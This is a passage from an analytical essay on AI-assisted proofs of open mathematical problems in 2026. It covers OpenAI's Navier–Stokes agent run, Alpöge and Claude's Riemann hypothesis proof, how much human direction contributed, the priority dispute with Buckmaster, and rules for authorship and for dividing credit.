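Adamczewski and Bloom didn't plan the extra attempts as an experiment, so budgets, agent setups and the number of attempts differed between problems. If an early success made them try a problem again, the solved problems received more attention than the others. They also left out attempts that crashed or were still running when they wrote the paper. An attempt ends as soon as it succeeds, while an unsuccessful one continues to its limit, so leaving out unfinished attempts probably inflates the success rates somewhat.

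The pricing mistake could also have affected the results in the other direction. When Astra had actually spent $300, its budget display showed about $160 spent and $140 left. An agent that knew it was almost out of money might have stopped exploring and started writing up its best idea. The official score is therefore a slightly uncertain measure of what Astra can do with exactly $300.

These weaknesses matter most for problems 1, 548 and 571, where one more or one fewer success would change the estimate considerably. They are unlikely to explain why Astra solved problem 74 six times out of six, once for only $47, and failed 172 times on 56 other problems. Astra might have solved some of those 56 with longer or better attempts, but the problems would still differ greatly in difficulty for the model.

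### Later solutions

According to Epoch AI's list on the benchmark's web page, 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by 29 October 2026, and the count was the same on 23 November. The 17 include Astra's five and solutions from anyone else, with or without AI. Many came from OpenAI's release of 6 October. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* credits those results to an internal model, apparently the one behind its Navier–Stokes result.

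Twelve more solutions in about two months is far more than expected from Astra's record. All 172 attempts on the 56 problems failed, so repeating them with the same model should produce at most about three successes, at the 95% level. So either the newer model is much better at these problems, or OpenAI and others made many more attempts, or being able to find a proof first and formalize it later helped.

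Cost is some evidence that the newer model is better. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that the October release cost $100 to $1,000 per result. If the Erdős problems cost that much, the newer model solved them with about as much compute as Astra had used without success. But OpenAI has not said how many times it tried each problem, and the estimate leaves out failures.

Like the Erdős results, a smaller test on another open problem suggests that a newer model can make a big difference. *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs* reports four attempts by each of six models. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 each solved the problem twice, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved it once. The other three models, including the earlier GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, never solved it. This evidence is weak, because a model that failed all four attempts could still have a true success rate of up to 53%.

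A success rate therefore describes a particular model on a particular problem. Astra's long series of failures is good evidence that repeating the same attempts would not have been worthwhile, but it poorly predicted how the next model would perform.

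## How much of the work was done by people

In the Erdős tests, people chose the problems and then left the agents to work alone. People were more involved in the two most famous AI proofs of 2026. During OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run, staff repeatedly changed what the agents worked on and what information they had. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, produced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis over weeks of work with the company's model, Claude. On the third view, such a result shows what a team of people and machines can do, but not what the model would have done with other people or on its own.

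Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis together, so their success supports a conclusion only about the pair. To conclude that Claude can prove it, one would need to see Claude succeed with someone else's guidance or with none. The proof also doesn't show that Alpöge could have succeeded without Claude, since mathematicians had failed for 167 years. If the chance of success is close to zero without the person and close to zero without the model, it makes little sense to ask what percentage of the proof each produced, just as it makes little sense to ask how much of a rectangle's area is due to its width.

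### Kinds of human direction

People can direct an AI system in at least five ways:

- **Choosing the problem.** A specialist can often tell which open problems lie just beyond existing methods and which are hopeless.
- **Knowing that a solution exists.** Someone who knows this has a reason to keep paying after many failures.
- **Giving hints.** A hint can be a technique, a simpler case to try first, or the information that a conjecture is false.
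- **Picking promising lines.** During a run, someone reads the partial results and moves effort towards the best of them.
- **Stopping.** Someone decides when to give up and when to accept a result as finished. A run that stops too early looks like a lack of ability.

A short hint can replace a great deal of computing. In the earlier example of a proof with 20 steps, the model gets each step right once in 100 tries. If a checker sees only the finished proof, telling the model one of the steps makes success 100 times more likely, about the same gain as making 100 times as many attempts. Three such hints make success a million times more likely. If a checker approves each useful step, one hint saves only about 100 of the 2,000 samples needed. Hints therefore matter most when the model gets no sign of progress until the end.

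The second round of First Proof allowed no hints or intervention, but the first two kinds of direction remained because the organizers had picked problems that people had already solved. A developer can reduce both by running a model on a long list of open problems that someone else compiled.

### The Navier–Stokes run of September 2026

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid. For an incompressible fluid of constant density, they are

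∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u*·∇)*u* = −∇*p* + *ν*Δ*u* + *f*, with ∇·*u* = 0

where *u* is the velocity of the fluid, *p* its pressure, *ν* its viscosity (internal friction) and *f* an outside force, such as gravity or a propeller. The problem is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million. Its official version lists four statements, and a proof of any one of them counts as a solution. Statements A and B are that a flow that starts smooth, with no outside force, stays smooth forever. Statements C and D are that some flow breaks down, and they allow a smooth outside force.

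OpenAI's system proved C and D. In its solution, the fluid starts at rest and a smooth force acts on it. Its speed then grows without bound in finite time, although its total energy stays finite.

The outside force gives a solver a lot of freedom, because one can write down almost any flow and then solve the equation for the *f* that would produce it. But if the speed of a flow goes to infinity, the force it needs will normally become infinite or rough too. OpenAI's solution is a vortex that spirals inward and stretches, in which the enormous terms cancel so precisely that a smooth force remains. This left open whether a fluid can break down with no outside force. According to Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University made heavy use of AI to produce a proof in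 November that it can.

People did much of the groundwork. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* credits Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa with a strategy that departed from what most specialists were doing. They added up infinitely many layers, each a well-behaved flow with a smooth force. Tao (2026) explained on Mastodon that each new layer is a small, localized, rapidly varying correction, which the slower layers amplify at just the right time. The sum broke down as they wanted, but its force was not smooth, and the remaining step was to fix that. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, told Quanta that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa were the heroes of the story. The agents therefore didn't start from the bare problem, especially since they could read a stored copy of the internet. A human solver would also have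 built on earlier work, as mathematicians always do.

On September 1, 2026, OpenAI's researchers heard a rumor that someone had solved two Millennium Prize Problems. They had also just seen a new internal model do unusually well on mathematics, so they set groups of agents to work on all the open Millennium problems, some other important problems and a few easier ones. One of the easier problems concerned the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents worked on it for about 50 hours and proved that an Euler flow can break down with no outside force.

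OpenAI's staff then concentrated on Navier–Stokes. A group of roughly 10,000 agents found the proof on September 5, about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to write and check it in Lean. The table lists the human decisions in OpenAI's account.

| What OpenAI's staff did | What the agents gained |
|---|---|
| Started the effort after hearing the rumor | A set of famous problems, some of them supposedly just solved |
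| Gave the statements for and against breakdown to separate groups | No group had to guess which was true |
| Included easier problems | A stepping stone, the Euler equations |
| Moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes | Many more attempts at the most promising problem |
| Put the Euler solution into their prompts | A worked example of a closely related breakdown |
| Encouraged groups to try different approaches | More variety than identical prompts would give |
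| Had Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, collect the best insights from each group, and passed them on | Partial results from other groups |
| Switched to a further trained version of the model | Greater ability partway through |

The table lists no mathematical ideas from people. The Euler solution came from the agents, and so did the insights that staff passed between groups. People acted more like the managers of a research institute, who decide what everyone works on and which results they hear about. Those choices can still be decisive. If the Euler solution was the key to Navier–Stokes, somebody had to notice its importance and give it to the other agents. It is unknown whether they would have succeeded without it. OpenAI's account paraphrases the prompts instead of quoting them, so readers can't rule out smaller hints.

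A program could probably have made most of these decisions. Anthropic's *How the two-thirds argument was found* describes an August campaign on the zeta function in which one Claude session coordinated dozens of launches of other Claude agents. Claude produced the document by rewriting the logs, with no human editing, and the result was much smaller than the one on Navier–Stokes. But the campaign makes it harder to argue that coordination needs a person.

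The change of model during the run complicates the argument for latent capability, which depends on fixed parameters. OpenAI hasn't said how much the newer version contributed.

### What the run cost

At GPT-6 Astra's public price, the 130 billion tokens used on Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million, which is consistent with the estimate of several million dollars that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI gave Quanta. Willison's figure of $15 million covers all the problems, so it is the better estimate of what it costs to try the hardest open problems and solve one. Neither figure includes the Lean work, the text the agents read, or staff time.

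The 10,000 Navier–Stokes agents used about 13 million tokens each, only slightly more than a single run was allowed in AISI's FrontierMath tests. They also sent 2.7 million messages, or about 270 each. So the work consisted of many long but not extraordinary runs that exchanged results.

The Euler proof was far cheaper. It took about 5,000 agent-hours, which would have cost roughly $40,000 to $90,000 if those agents produced tokens at the same pace as the 10,000 later ones. The range depends on whether the later agents ran for all 88 hours or only for the last 38. This rough estimate suggests that the step that led OpenAI to concentrate on Navier–Stokes took about 1% of the money.

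### The rumor as information

A rumor that someone has solved a problem can change whether anyone pays for an attempt, even though the rumor contains no mathematics. Suppose a developer thinks that a $6.5 million run has a 1% chance of solving a famous problem. At that rate, a solution costs $650 million on average, which few companies would pay. If a rumor raises the estimate to 20%, the average cost falls to $32.5 million and the run goes ahead, although the model and the difficulty of the problem are unchanged.

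The rumor contained very little information. Picking one of the six open Millennium problems takes 2.6 bits, and knowing whether to prove or disprove a statement takes one more, while a proof contains far more. OpenAI's staff didn't fully use even these few bits, since they tried every open Millennium problem and tried both to prove and to disprove the Navier–Stokes statement.

The rumor was also wrong. OpenAI later realized that it was about Alpöge and Buckmaster, who had proved that the Euler equations can break down under a smooth force but had not solved Navier–Stokes. So the agents succeeded even though nobody had shown that the problem was within reach, and the rumor seems to have mattered mainly because it got the effort started. Willison compares this to computer security, where a rumor of a bug can now be enough to get someone to set agents looking for it.

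Besides a rumor, data from Alpöge and Buckmaster's own work may have reached OpenAI's model. The two had put their drafts into Codex for most of a year, which became part of the dispute over priority. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw this work before it was public. It thinks it unlikely, but can't rule out, that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. If that happened, some human direction entered through training and would be missing from any list of decisions made during the run.

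### The Riemann hypothesis proof of November 2026

On November 20, 2026, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in a four-page letter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the passages where Alpöge describes what he and Claude each contributed.

The proof derives from a method Sergei Stepanov developed and used to prove a version of the hypothesis for curves over finite fields. The task there is to count the points on a curve. Stepanov's method constructs a polynomial that vanishes many times at each of these points. A nonzero one-variable polynomial of degree *D* can vanish *m* times at no more than *D*/*m* points, so a high multiplicity *m* gives a tight limit on the count. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of multiplicity, because finding it would require something like differentiating a whole number.

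Alpöge writes that he directed the effort he shared with Claude toward combining two quite different ideas from a simplified setting, one of them already "new and shocking". He then found the right place to apply them in the full problem. After that, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." The ideas from the simplified setting led them to theta lifts, which turn a highly symmetric function attached to one group into one attached to another. A chain of these lifts could imitate multiplicity. For a sum over primes up to *X*, Claude suggested a chain of about √*X* lifts, which Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians. He says there were tens of such moments.

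Accounts of who had the decisive idea differ slightly. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge credits Claude with the chain. In the passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge credits Claude with the length of the chain and writes that the earlier ideas "led us" to examine chains at all. The difference shows how hard it is, even for a participant, to tell afterwards who contributed what to a conversation.

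Alpöge's timeline covers the 41 days from October 6 to November 16. It starts with a result OpenAI released in October, which used a determinant in the style of Stepanov, so the team that proved the Riemann hypothesis also depended on another company's model. Part of Alpöge's contribution was to see within weeks that this result might lead to the full hypothesis.

He released the proof only as Lean code, in 175,187 files with about 17 million lines and no comments. The final theorem uses the definition of the Riemann hypothesis already in Mathlib, Lean's community library, so nobody had to trust a new definition. Four more theorems extend the result to Dirichlet *L*-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13. Rubinstein finished his own checks the next day (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). He found that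 every file compiled, that the theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms, and that both Lean's kernel and a second, independently written kernel accepted the whole proof. On the same day, the groups that maintain Lean and Mathlib declared "full confidence" in the proof, according to TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026).

There was no paper to read. Alpöge's letter mentioned a prose version of more than 250,000 pages, and many commentators repeated the number. On November 23 he said it had been a joke, according to Le Fil IA's *« C'était une blague »* (2026). He also admitted his code was full of junk, but pointed out it compiles.

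Others quickly began to clean up the proof. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a Lean proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. It passed the same kinds of checks. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide to the argument with the help of Claude, Codex and Google's Gemini. The guide reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen statements in classical language but doesn't prove any of them outright, so it is not yet a readable proof.

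### How much Alpöge mattered

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that Alpöge's guidance was essential and that current AI could not have found the proof on its own. He quotes Christian Szegedy, a pioneer of AI for mathematics, who said that Alpöge "made all the right (life) choices at the right time". Alpöge's letter supports Marcus's argument, since Alpöge chose which ideas to combine and where to apply them, rather than just asking for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

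*The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates 2026) describes the proof as the moment when people realized that AI had overtaken them in perhaps the hardest kind of mental work. Alpöge's letter also supports this. He credits Claude with the most surprising step, and according to Maier he writes that he hasn't yet mastered large parts of the argument. He can't have worked out those parts in detail himself, so most of the proof by volume, and probably much of its difficult mathematics, must have come from Claude.

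Both readings can be true. Alpöge may have made a few choices that Claude would have been very unlikely to make, and Claude may have done more mathematics than any person could do in six weeks. In the 20-step example, someone who supplies three steps has done 15% of them and made success a million times more likely.

Marcus's stronger claim, that AI could not have done it alone, goes beyond the evidence, because one guided success doesn't show that an unguided attempt would fail. The best evidence for his claim is an earlier attempt at the same problem. Anthropic reported in August that a user who was not a mathematician had given Claude the Riemann hypothesis and offered only encouragement. After about 650 failed ideas, Claude produced a new result about the zeta function but did not prove the hypothesis. Scientific American judged in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest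 problem* that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than before.

Comparing the two attempts doesn't show that Alpöge made the difference, because the user wasn't the only thing that changed between August and November. The model probably changed too, and OpenAI's October release had added to the published mathematics. The amount of computing may also have changed. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) points out that Alpöge hasn't disclosed how much he used.

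Alpöge's record suggests that his results aren't only luck. Besides the results on fluids, TechSpot mentions a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem in algebraic geometry. Anthropic's Fable model found the counterexample, and Alpöge reported it over the summer. *Initial Thoughts on RH* (Persiflage, 2026), a blog post by a number theorist, calls him perhaps the most adept individual at getting new theorems out of AI, but its author can't tell how much of this is skill and how much is access to better models and more compute. The post at first compared Alpöge to someone who finds a book in a library and takes it off the shelf. After a reader objected, the author agreed that the comparison made Alpöge sound too passive and added, "I don't know how to judge Levent's achievement."

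Alpöge's letter is also testimony from an interested party. He works for the company that sells Claude, and he published the letter a day after the company went public. He says the cynical reading of that timing is false. His employer benefits if readers give Claude much of the credit, but his own reputation benefits if they give it to him, so it's hard to say which way his account might be biased.

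### How to measure human direction

The easiest improvement would be to publish the prompts. Readers could then look for hints, and other researchers could repeat the run. OpenAI offered to show Alpöge and Buckmaster all of its Navier–Stokes prompts, but that doesn't let anyone else check them. Anthropic went further for August's zeta function result and published an annotated transcript of one agent's run. The transcript includes some messages from the Claude session that coordinated the work, and its notes cite numbered messages so that readers can check them. It omits the model's private reasoning and shows only the length of each silent interval. This omission matters less than it seems for measuring what people contributed, since people contribute through messages. A similar record for the Riemann proof would settle much of the argument about Alpöge's part in it.

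Prompts show what people supplied but not whether it was needed. To find that out, researchers can run the same model again with a hint removed and compare the success rates:

value of a hint = success rate with the hint ÷ success rate without it

Suppose a model solves a problem in 20% of attempts with a hint and in 0.2% without it. The hint makes each attempt 100 times as likely to succeed. If an attempt costs $200, a solution costs $1,000 on average with the hint and $100,000 without it, so the hint replaces $99,000 of computing. The same method works for the decisions in the Navier–Stokes run. One could change one decision at a time, by withholding the Euler solution, keeping the groups apart or leaving the old model in place.

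This is expensive on a famous problem. Ten more Navier–Stokes runs without the Euler solution would cost about $65 million. Even if all ten failed, the true success rate without it could be as high as 26%, and the single success with it is compatible with any rate above 5%. Those ranges overlap, so the runs might not show that the Euler solution helped. Ten reruns of the Euler problem, at $40,000 to $90,000 each, would be a much better use of money. Researchers could learn how often 100 agents succeed, and then vary what people tell the agents.

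Contamination also makes reruns less informative once a proof is public. The people running the test might give the model hints too, without meaning to, because they now know that the Riemann hypothesis is true and that chains of theta lifts work. Fixed prompts would prevent this.

A third method is to give the same problem, model and budget to different users. If number theorists succeed much more often than engineers, expertise matters. If Alpöge succeeds much more often than other number theorists, his particular skill matters, which would answer the question Persiflage leaves open. Researchers should assign the problems at random, because otherwise the best users will pick the easiest ones. They could do this now with moderately hard open problems and public models, for hundreds of dollars per attempt.

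### Results without guidance

One reply to the third view is that AI systems also solve open problems without human guidance. GPT-6 Astra did so in the Erdős tests, and most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. If a model can do this alone, people aren't a necessary part of the team.

Some of the October results are important. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* (2026) describes the proof that Landau–Siegel zeros do not exist. If they did, primes would behave very strangely in certain sequences, and Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal and others had spent decades trying to rule them out. The same release contained the bound of 7/8 on zeta zeros, part of a result mathematicians call the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Tao called it the "biggest advance on the subject in 50 years", according to TechSpot. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens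 Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have since worked through the proof, so confidence in it doesn't depend on a computer check alone.

These results are evidence that AI can do serious work without a mathematician working alongside it. They are weaker evidence that it needs no human direction, because the most impressive one, the quasi-Riemann result, did not come from OpenAI's standard procedure.

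The most famous problems have so far required more from people. In September, OpenAI set its agents on all the open Millennium Prize Problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, which they didn't solve. This was not a full test, because staff moved agents away once Navier–Stokes looked promising. Claude's attempt in August, with only encouragement, also failed. For the proofs that succeeded, either staff redirected thousands of agents or a mathematician chose the ideas. But the fact that earlier models failed without guidance doesn't show that guidance will remain necessary.

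Work on the Euler equations suggests that the need for human help can shrink quickly. Alpöge and Buckmaster worked for almost a year, mostly with Claude and GPT-5.6 Sol, before their breakthrough in August on the version with a smooth force. Weeks later, about 100 agents with a newer model settled the version without a force in 50 hours, and OpenAI mentions no mathematical help from people. The agents had the advantage of being able to read the work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, and OpenAI can't fully rule out that its training data reflected Alpöge and Buckmaster's sessions. Still, the difference between a year of expert guidance and two days of largely independent work is too large to ignore, and how much human help a proof needs depends partly on the model used.

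## Who should get credit for an AI-assisted proof

Mathematicians use the word "credit" for causing a result, finding its key idea, answering for its correctness and making it understandable to others. So even a complete record of what people and models did wouldn't settle who deserves credit for a proof. In the past, the same few people usually did all four, so their names on a paper covered every kind of credit.

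AI-assisted work often splits these roles. Liu describes a case from August 2026, when Alpöge posted a 108-page manuscript that Claude had produced under his direction. It answers a question from 1947 about whether the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure (roughly, whether it can be described consistently with complex coordinates). P. Engel then made the proof readable by writing a self-contained exposition, and B. Alexeev gave others a strong reason to trust it by formalizing it in Lean. Alpöge and Claude produced the result, but this division of labor doesn't show which of them had the key idea.

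### The dispute over Navier–Stokes

The best-known argument about credit began in September, when two groups announced results about fluids 12 hours apart. The dates in the table come from OpenAI, Quanta Magazine and Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| August 15 | Buckmaster and Alpöge find a proof that an Euler flow can break down under a smooth force |
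| August 22 | They have a version of the proof verified in Lean |
| August 28 | OpenAI starts training a new internal model |
| September 1 | OpenAI hears a rumor about two Millennium problems and launches its agents |
| September 5 | The agents find the Navier–Stokes proof |
| September 6 | OpenAI finishes the Lean check and talks to Buckmaster |
| September 7 | Buckmaster announces the pair's results shortly before midnight |
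| September 8 | OpenAI announces its own |

The two sides largely agree on who proved what. OpenAI acknowledges that the pair were first to prove the result for the Euler equations with a force, and claims the Navier–Stokes result for itself. The two sides disagree about how OpenAI treated the pair and whether the pair's work influenced OpenAI's proof.

OpenAI says it contacted the pair after the Lean check because it believed they had also solved Navier–Stokes. TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* reports that Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, says Alpöge had already written to an OpenAI employee, unprompted, on the Wednesday of that week. Willison says the pair approached OpenAI after hearing that the rumor had reached the company.

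In his first message to Alpöge, Bubeck said that a model had proved the Navier–Stokes result "with very little human input". He offered to share everything, including the prompts, and added, "All the academic accolades for this historic result goes to you and Tristan." By his account, he made this offer believing that the pair had solved Navier–Stokes, and only learned in the call with Buckmaster that they had solved the Euler problem instead.

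Buckmaster says that OpenAI then made two proposals. Awan (2026), in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?*, describes the first as letting the pair publish their Euler result before OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes result. The second was for Buckmaster to write a paper presenting OpenAI's result. He declined both. Live Science reports that both proposals required removing Alpöge as an author, but Buckmaster says that only the second did.

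Both sides agree that Bubeck raised Alpöge's employment at Anthropic. Buckmaster says that Bubeck twice said he wanted Alpöge removed from authorship. In Bubeck's version, as summarized by TNW, they were discussing a rewrite of OpenAI's proof with Buckmaster as lead author, and he thought it inappropriate for a rival's employee to be an author of OpenAI's work. He denies ever asking to remove Alpöge from Alpöge's own work. He also says the pair had admitted to using internal Anthropic models, so he couldn't treat Alpöge as an independent academic. Buckmaster describes the project as a purely personal collaboration with no official involvement by either employer.

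At the end of the call, Buckmaster said he would go public, and Bubeck asked why he would ruin his career. Buckmaster took this as a threat. Bubeck has apologized for the wording and says he retracted it immediately, but also says he was facing "a litany of slander". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said everyone on his team had acted with integrity. Nobody independent has examined the messages and calls as a whole.

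### Whether the pair's work reached the model

Buckmaster was suspicious because OpenAI's theorem used an outside force, and almost nobody he knew was working on that version of the problem. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's, but its Euler proof was entirely different. Altman wrote that the approaches appeared to differ.

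The similarity between the two teams' methods is weak evidence that anything leaked. The official prize problem includes the versions with a force, and OpenAI gave all four versions to its agents. The strategy was also public, because Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had been publishing on it for years. Quanta Magazine concludes that both teams owe them a clear intellectual debt, whatever the outcome of the dispute. They are among the people with the best claim to the key idea, but they took no part in the argument over priority.

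The drafts that the pair had put into Codex raise the harder issue. Buckmaster asked whether the new model had access to them or had been trained on them. He was told that the model did not look up user data, but he got no answer about training.

A draft could influence a proof if an agent read it during the run or if the model was trained on it beforehand. In its first statement, on September 8, OpenAI firmly denied only that agents had read the drafts. The dates alone don't rule out influence through training, because the pair's breakthrough came 13 days before OpenAI began training the model.

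OpenAI soon took a firmer position. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*, the company said in a statement to the New York Times the next evening that it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months to have influenced the system in any way, including through training. Awan reports that OpenAI later added this claim to its own account, and concludes that there is no basis for saying the company trained on the pair's unpublished proof.

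That is a fair reading of the public evidence. The two months include the August breakthrough, so the denial covers the most valuable drafts. But the pair had worked for most of a year, and the denial concerns only Buckmaster's prompts, not Alpöge's. Accepting it also requires trusting OpenAI's knowledge of its own training data, a day after the company said it couldn't be sure.

Whether OpenAI could have trained on Buckmaster's work also depends partly on his subscription. Axios notes that OpenAI doesn't train on business customers' data by default, while people with personal ChatGPT accounts have to opt out. Live Science could not establish which kind of agreement covered Buckmaster's use of Codex. TNW lists the evidence that would settle the matter: the products and plans the pair used, whether that data was eligible for training, and the logs of OpenAI's agents. Buckmaster has called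 for an independent investigation.

Even if no draft reached the model, OpenAI had heard the rumor. According to Live Science, Tao warned that a rumor alone can now set off an enormous AI effort before the original project is finished. He fears that mathematicians will stop sharing promising ideas. Giving most of the credit to whoever finishes first discourages sharing, and more so when a company can finish in days.

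### Who signs the paper

On December 2, 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. The decades-old question is whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space maps some closed subspace, other than the zero subspace and the whole space, into itself. The paper constructs an operator that doesn't. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, a December 2026 article from Matemáticas y sus fronteras, an internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

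The case for Claude signing the paper is that readers then know where the argument came from. If the researchers had signed because they confirmed the proof, readers would probably have assumed that they also found it. But readers also expect whoever signs a paper to answer questions, correct mistakes and accept blame. A model can answer questions about a proof, but it has no career or reputation to lose if the answers are wrong. In practice, Anthropic is responsible for this paper, even though Claude's name is on it.

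In October, OpenAI instead credited its 722 manuscripts to the company, with no human authors, as Liu notes. A company can at least withdraw a paper, and OpenAI did withdraw three. But readers can't tell from the company's name whether a particular person understands the argument.

The more traditional position is that people sign and disclose how they used AI. It is the position of the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics, a set of 23 recommendations that the International Mathematical Union endorsed in June 2026. Tao quotes its principle that "credit and responsibility continue to belong to humans within the mathematical community". The declaration also asks authors to

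- describe their tools and computing resources in a separate section
- make a serious effort to find and credit the sources of the ideas
- state openly when they can't trace those sources
- provide a formal proof where that is feasible

Reporting computing resources, as requested, would fill one of the gaps in most announcements of AI proofs. The request about sources is harder to meet. A mathematician can usually remember which papers and conversations led to an idea, but someone using a model can't see which of its training texts mattered. An honest author may therefore have to write that the origin of a step is unknown.

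The Committee on Publication Ethics, whose guidance many journals follow, similarly decided in 2023 that an AI tool can't be an author because it can't take responsibility for the work. Under a rule the preprint server arXiv adopted the same year, authors must report significant use of text-generating tools, may not list such a tool as an author, and remain fully responsible for the content. Under either policy, a person would have to be named as an author on the invariant subspace paper.

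A disclosure of AI use can be short. Tao, for example, reports using AI on his own essay to search the literature, generate diagrams, autocomplete text and turn his slides into a paper. But a short disclosure is misleading when AI did most of the mathematics, because "the author used Claude" could describe anything from a spelling check to a whole proof.

A third approach avoids this by listing contributions by kind, as Tao's public wiki of AI contributions to Erdős problems does. The wiki separates solutions that AI produced alone from those it produced with people, and records whether a later search found the result in existing literature. It lists literature searches, formalizations and rewritten proofs separately. This is useful for cases like Problem 397, which turned out to be an old competition question, because an entry can report that the AI's proof was correct without crediting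 the AI with a new theorem.

### Tests that a human author would have to pass

If people sign papers they didn't fully write, journals need a way to tell whether they can vouch for the work. Tao suggests that a result should not be published unless its authors can convincingly show that they could give a clear, expert-level talk on it, with correct mathematics and proper attribution. He considers a proof incomplete if nobody can explain it, even when Lean has accepted it.

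Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis would probably have failed Tao's test when he released it, since he admitted that he had not mastered large parts of the argument. The test concerns whether a result is ready to join the literature, where others have to learn from it, so failing it doesn't make the theorem doubtful. The test would also give authors a reason to understand a proof before they announce it. But a correct and useful theorem might wait for years, which would be a serious drawback if other people could build on it immediately.

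Weinreich (2026), in *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics*, opposes any use of AI in mathematics but, in case that becomes normal, proposes a more radical version of the same idea. Anyone who demonstrates the understanding expected of an author could claim co-ownership of a work, even years after publication. Some papers might have hundreds of co-owners. Journals would check each person's understanding, which could take as long as a graduate course. Weinreich rejects both "Claude" as an author and lists of thousands of names because neither guarantees that any author understands the work or takes responsibility for it.

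Co-ownership would give an accurate list of the people who can explain a proof, but it would remove most of the information about who found it. For example, a student who mastered the Riemann proof in 2030 would have the same status as Alpöge.

The Clay Mathematics Institute considers paying its $1 million prize only after a solution has appeared in an approved outlet, survived at least two years of scrutiny and gained broad acceptance among mathematicians, according to TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem*. OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the prize. Altman says the company offered to suggest that Buckmaster and Alpöge receive it, although they had not proved the theorem.

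### Two rules for dividing the credit

These judgments can't be replaced by a calculation that credits whatever the result would not exist without. That rule is natural, but it doesn't determine how to divide credit among several necessary contributions. Suppose a proof needs a person who supplies a hint, a model that writes the argument and a budget that pays for the run. The rule makes each of them responsible for the whole result, so the credit adds up to 300%.

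The rule also credits too many people. OpenAI might not have attempted Navier–Stokes in September without the rumor, so under the rule, whoever started the rumor would deserve full credit for the proof despite contributing no mathematics.

The rule can also credit too few contributors. Weinreich describes an experiment by the mathematician Ronnie Cheng, who had finished a combinatorics paper and, before releasing it, gave the same project to the AI system Danus. Danus produced an equivalent proof without access to Cheng's work. Cheng and Danus each proved the theorem, so it would still exist if either one had not, and the rule therefore gives credit to neither.

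Game theory offers a more careful rule, the Shapley value. Let *v*(*S*) be the chance that a group *S* of participants produces the result. Imagine that they join one at a time, and credit each with the increase in *v* when they arrive. A participant's share is the average over all possible orders:

share of *i* = average over all orders of *v*(those before *i*, together with *i*) − *v*(those before *i*)

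For Cheng and Danus, whoever comes first raises *v* from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in half the orders, so each gets half the credit, which is more sensible than zero.

In the example with a person, a model and a budget, *v* is 1 when all three are present and 0 otherwise. The three can be added in six orders. In each order, the first two add nothing and the last raises *v* from 0 to 1. Each of the three is last in two of the six orders, so each gets one third of the credit.

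These shares are equal regardless of what the participants did. The person may have written one sentence or worked for a year, the model may have produced ten lines or 17 million, and the budget may have been $200 or $6.5 million. The calculation uses only the fact that the proof fails without the person, the model or the budget. An equal split therefore can't show that people and machines contributed equally to the mathematics.

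The shares of credit change only when an attempt has some chance of success without the model, the budget or the hint. Suppose that 20% of attempts with all three succeed, and that attempts with only the model and the budget sometimes succeed too.

| Success rate without the person | Person's share | Model's share | Budget's share |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 0.2% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 33.5% |
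| 10% | 16.7% | 41.7% | 41.7% |
| 20% | 0% | 50% | 50% |

The calculation in the table is less useful for famous problems than it looks, because the first column requires many attempts with and without the person, and nobody has made those attempts. If someone does make them, the success rates will be more informative than the shares.

The result also depends on how one counts the participants. If the hint needed two people, each of the four necessary participants would get a quarter of the credit, and people would get half instead of a third. For Navier–Stokes, one could add Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, the staff who moved agents between problems, and the engineers who trained the model. Each addition would change everyone's share, even though the facts about the run would stay the same.

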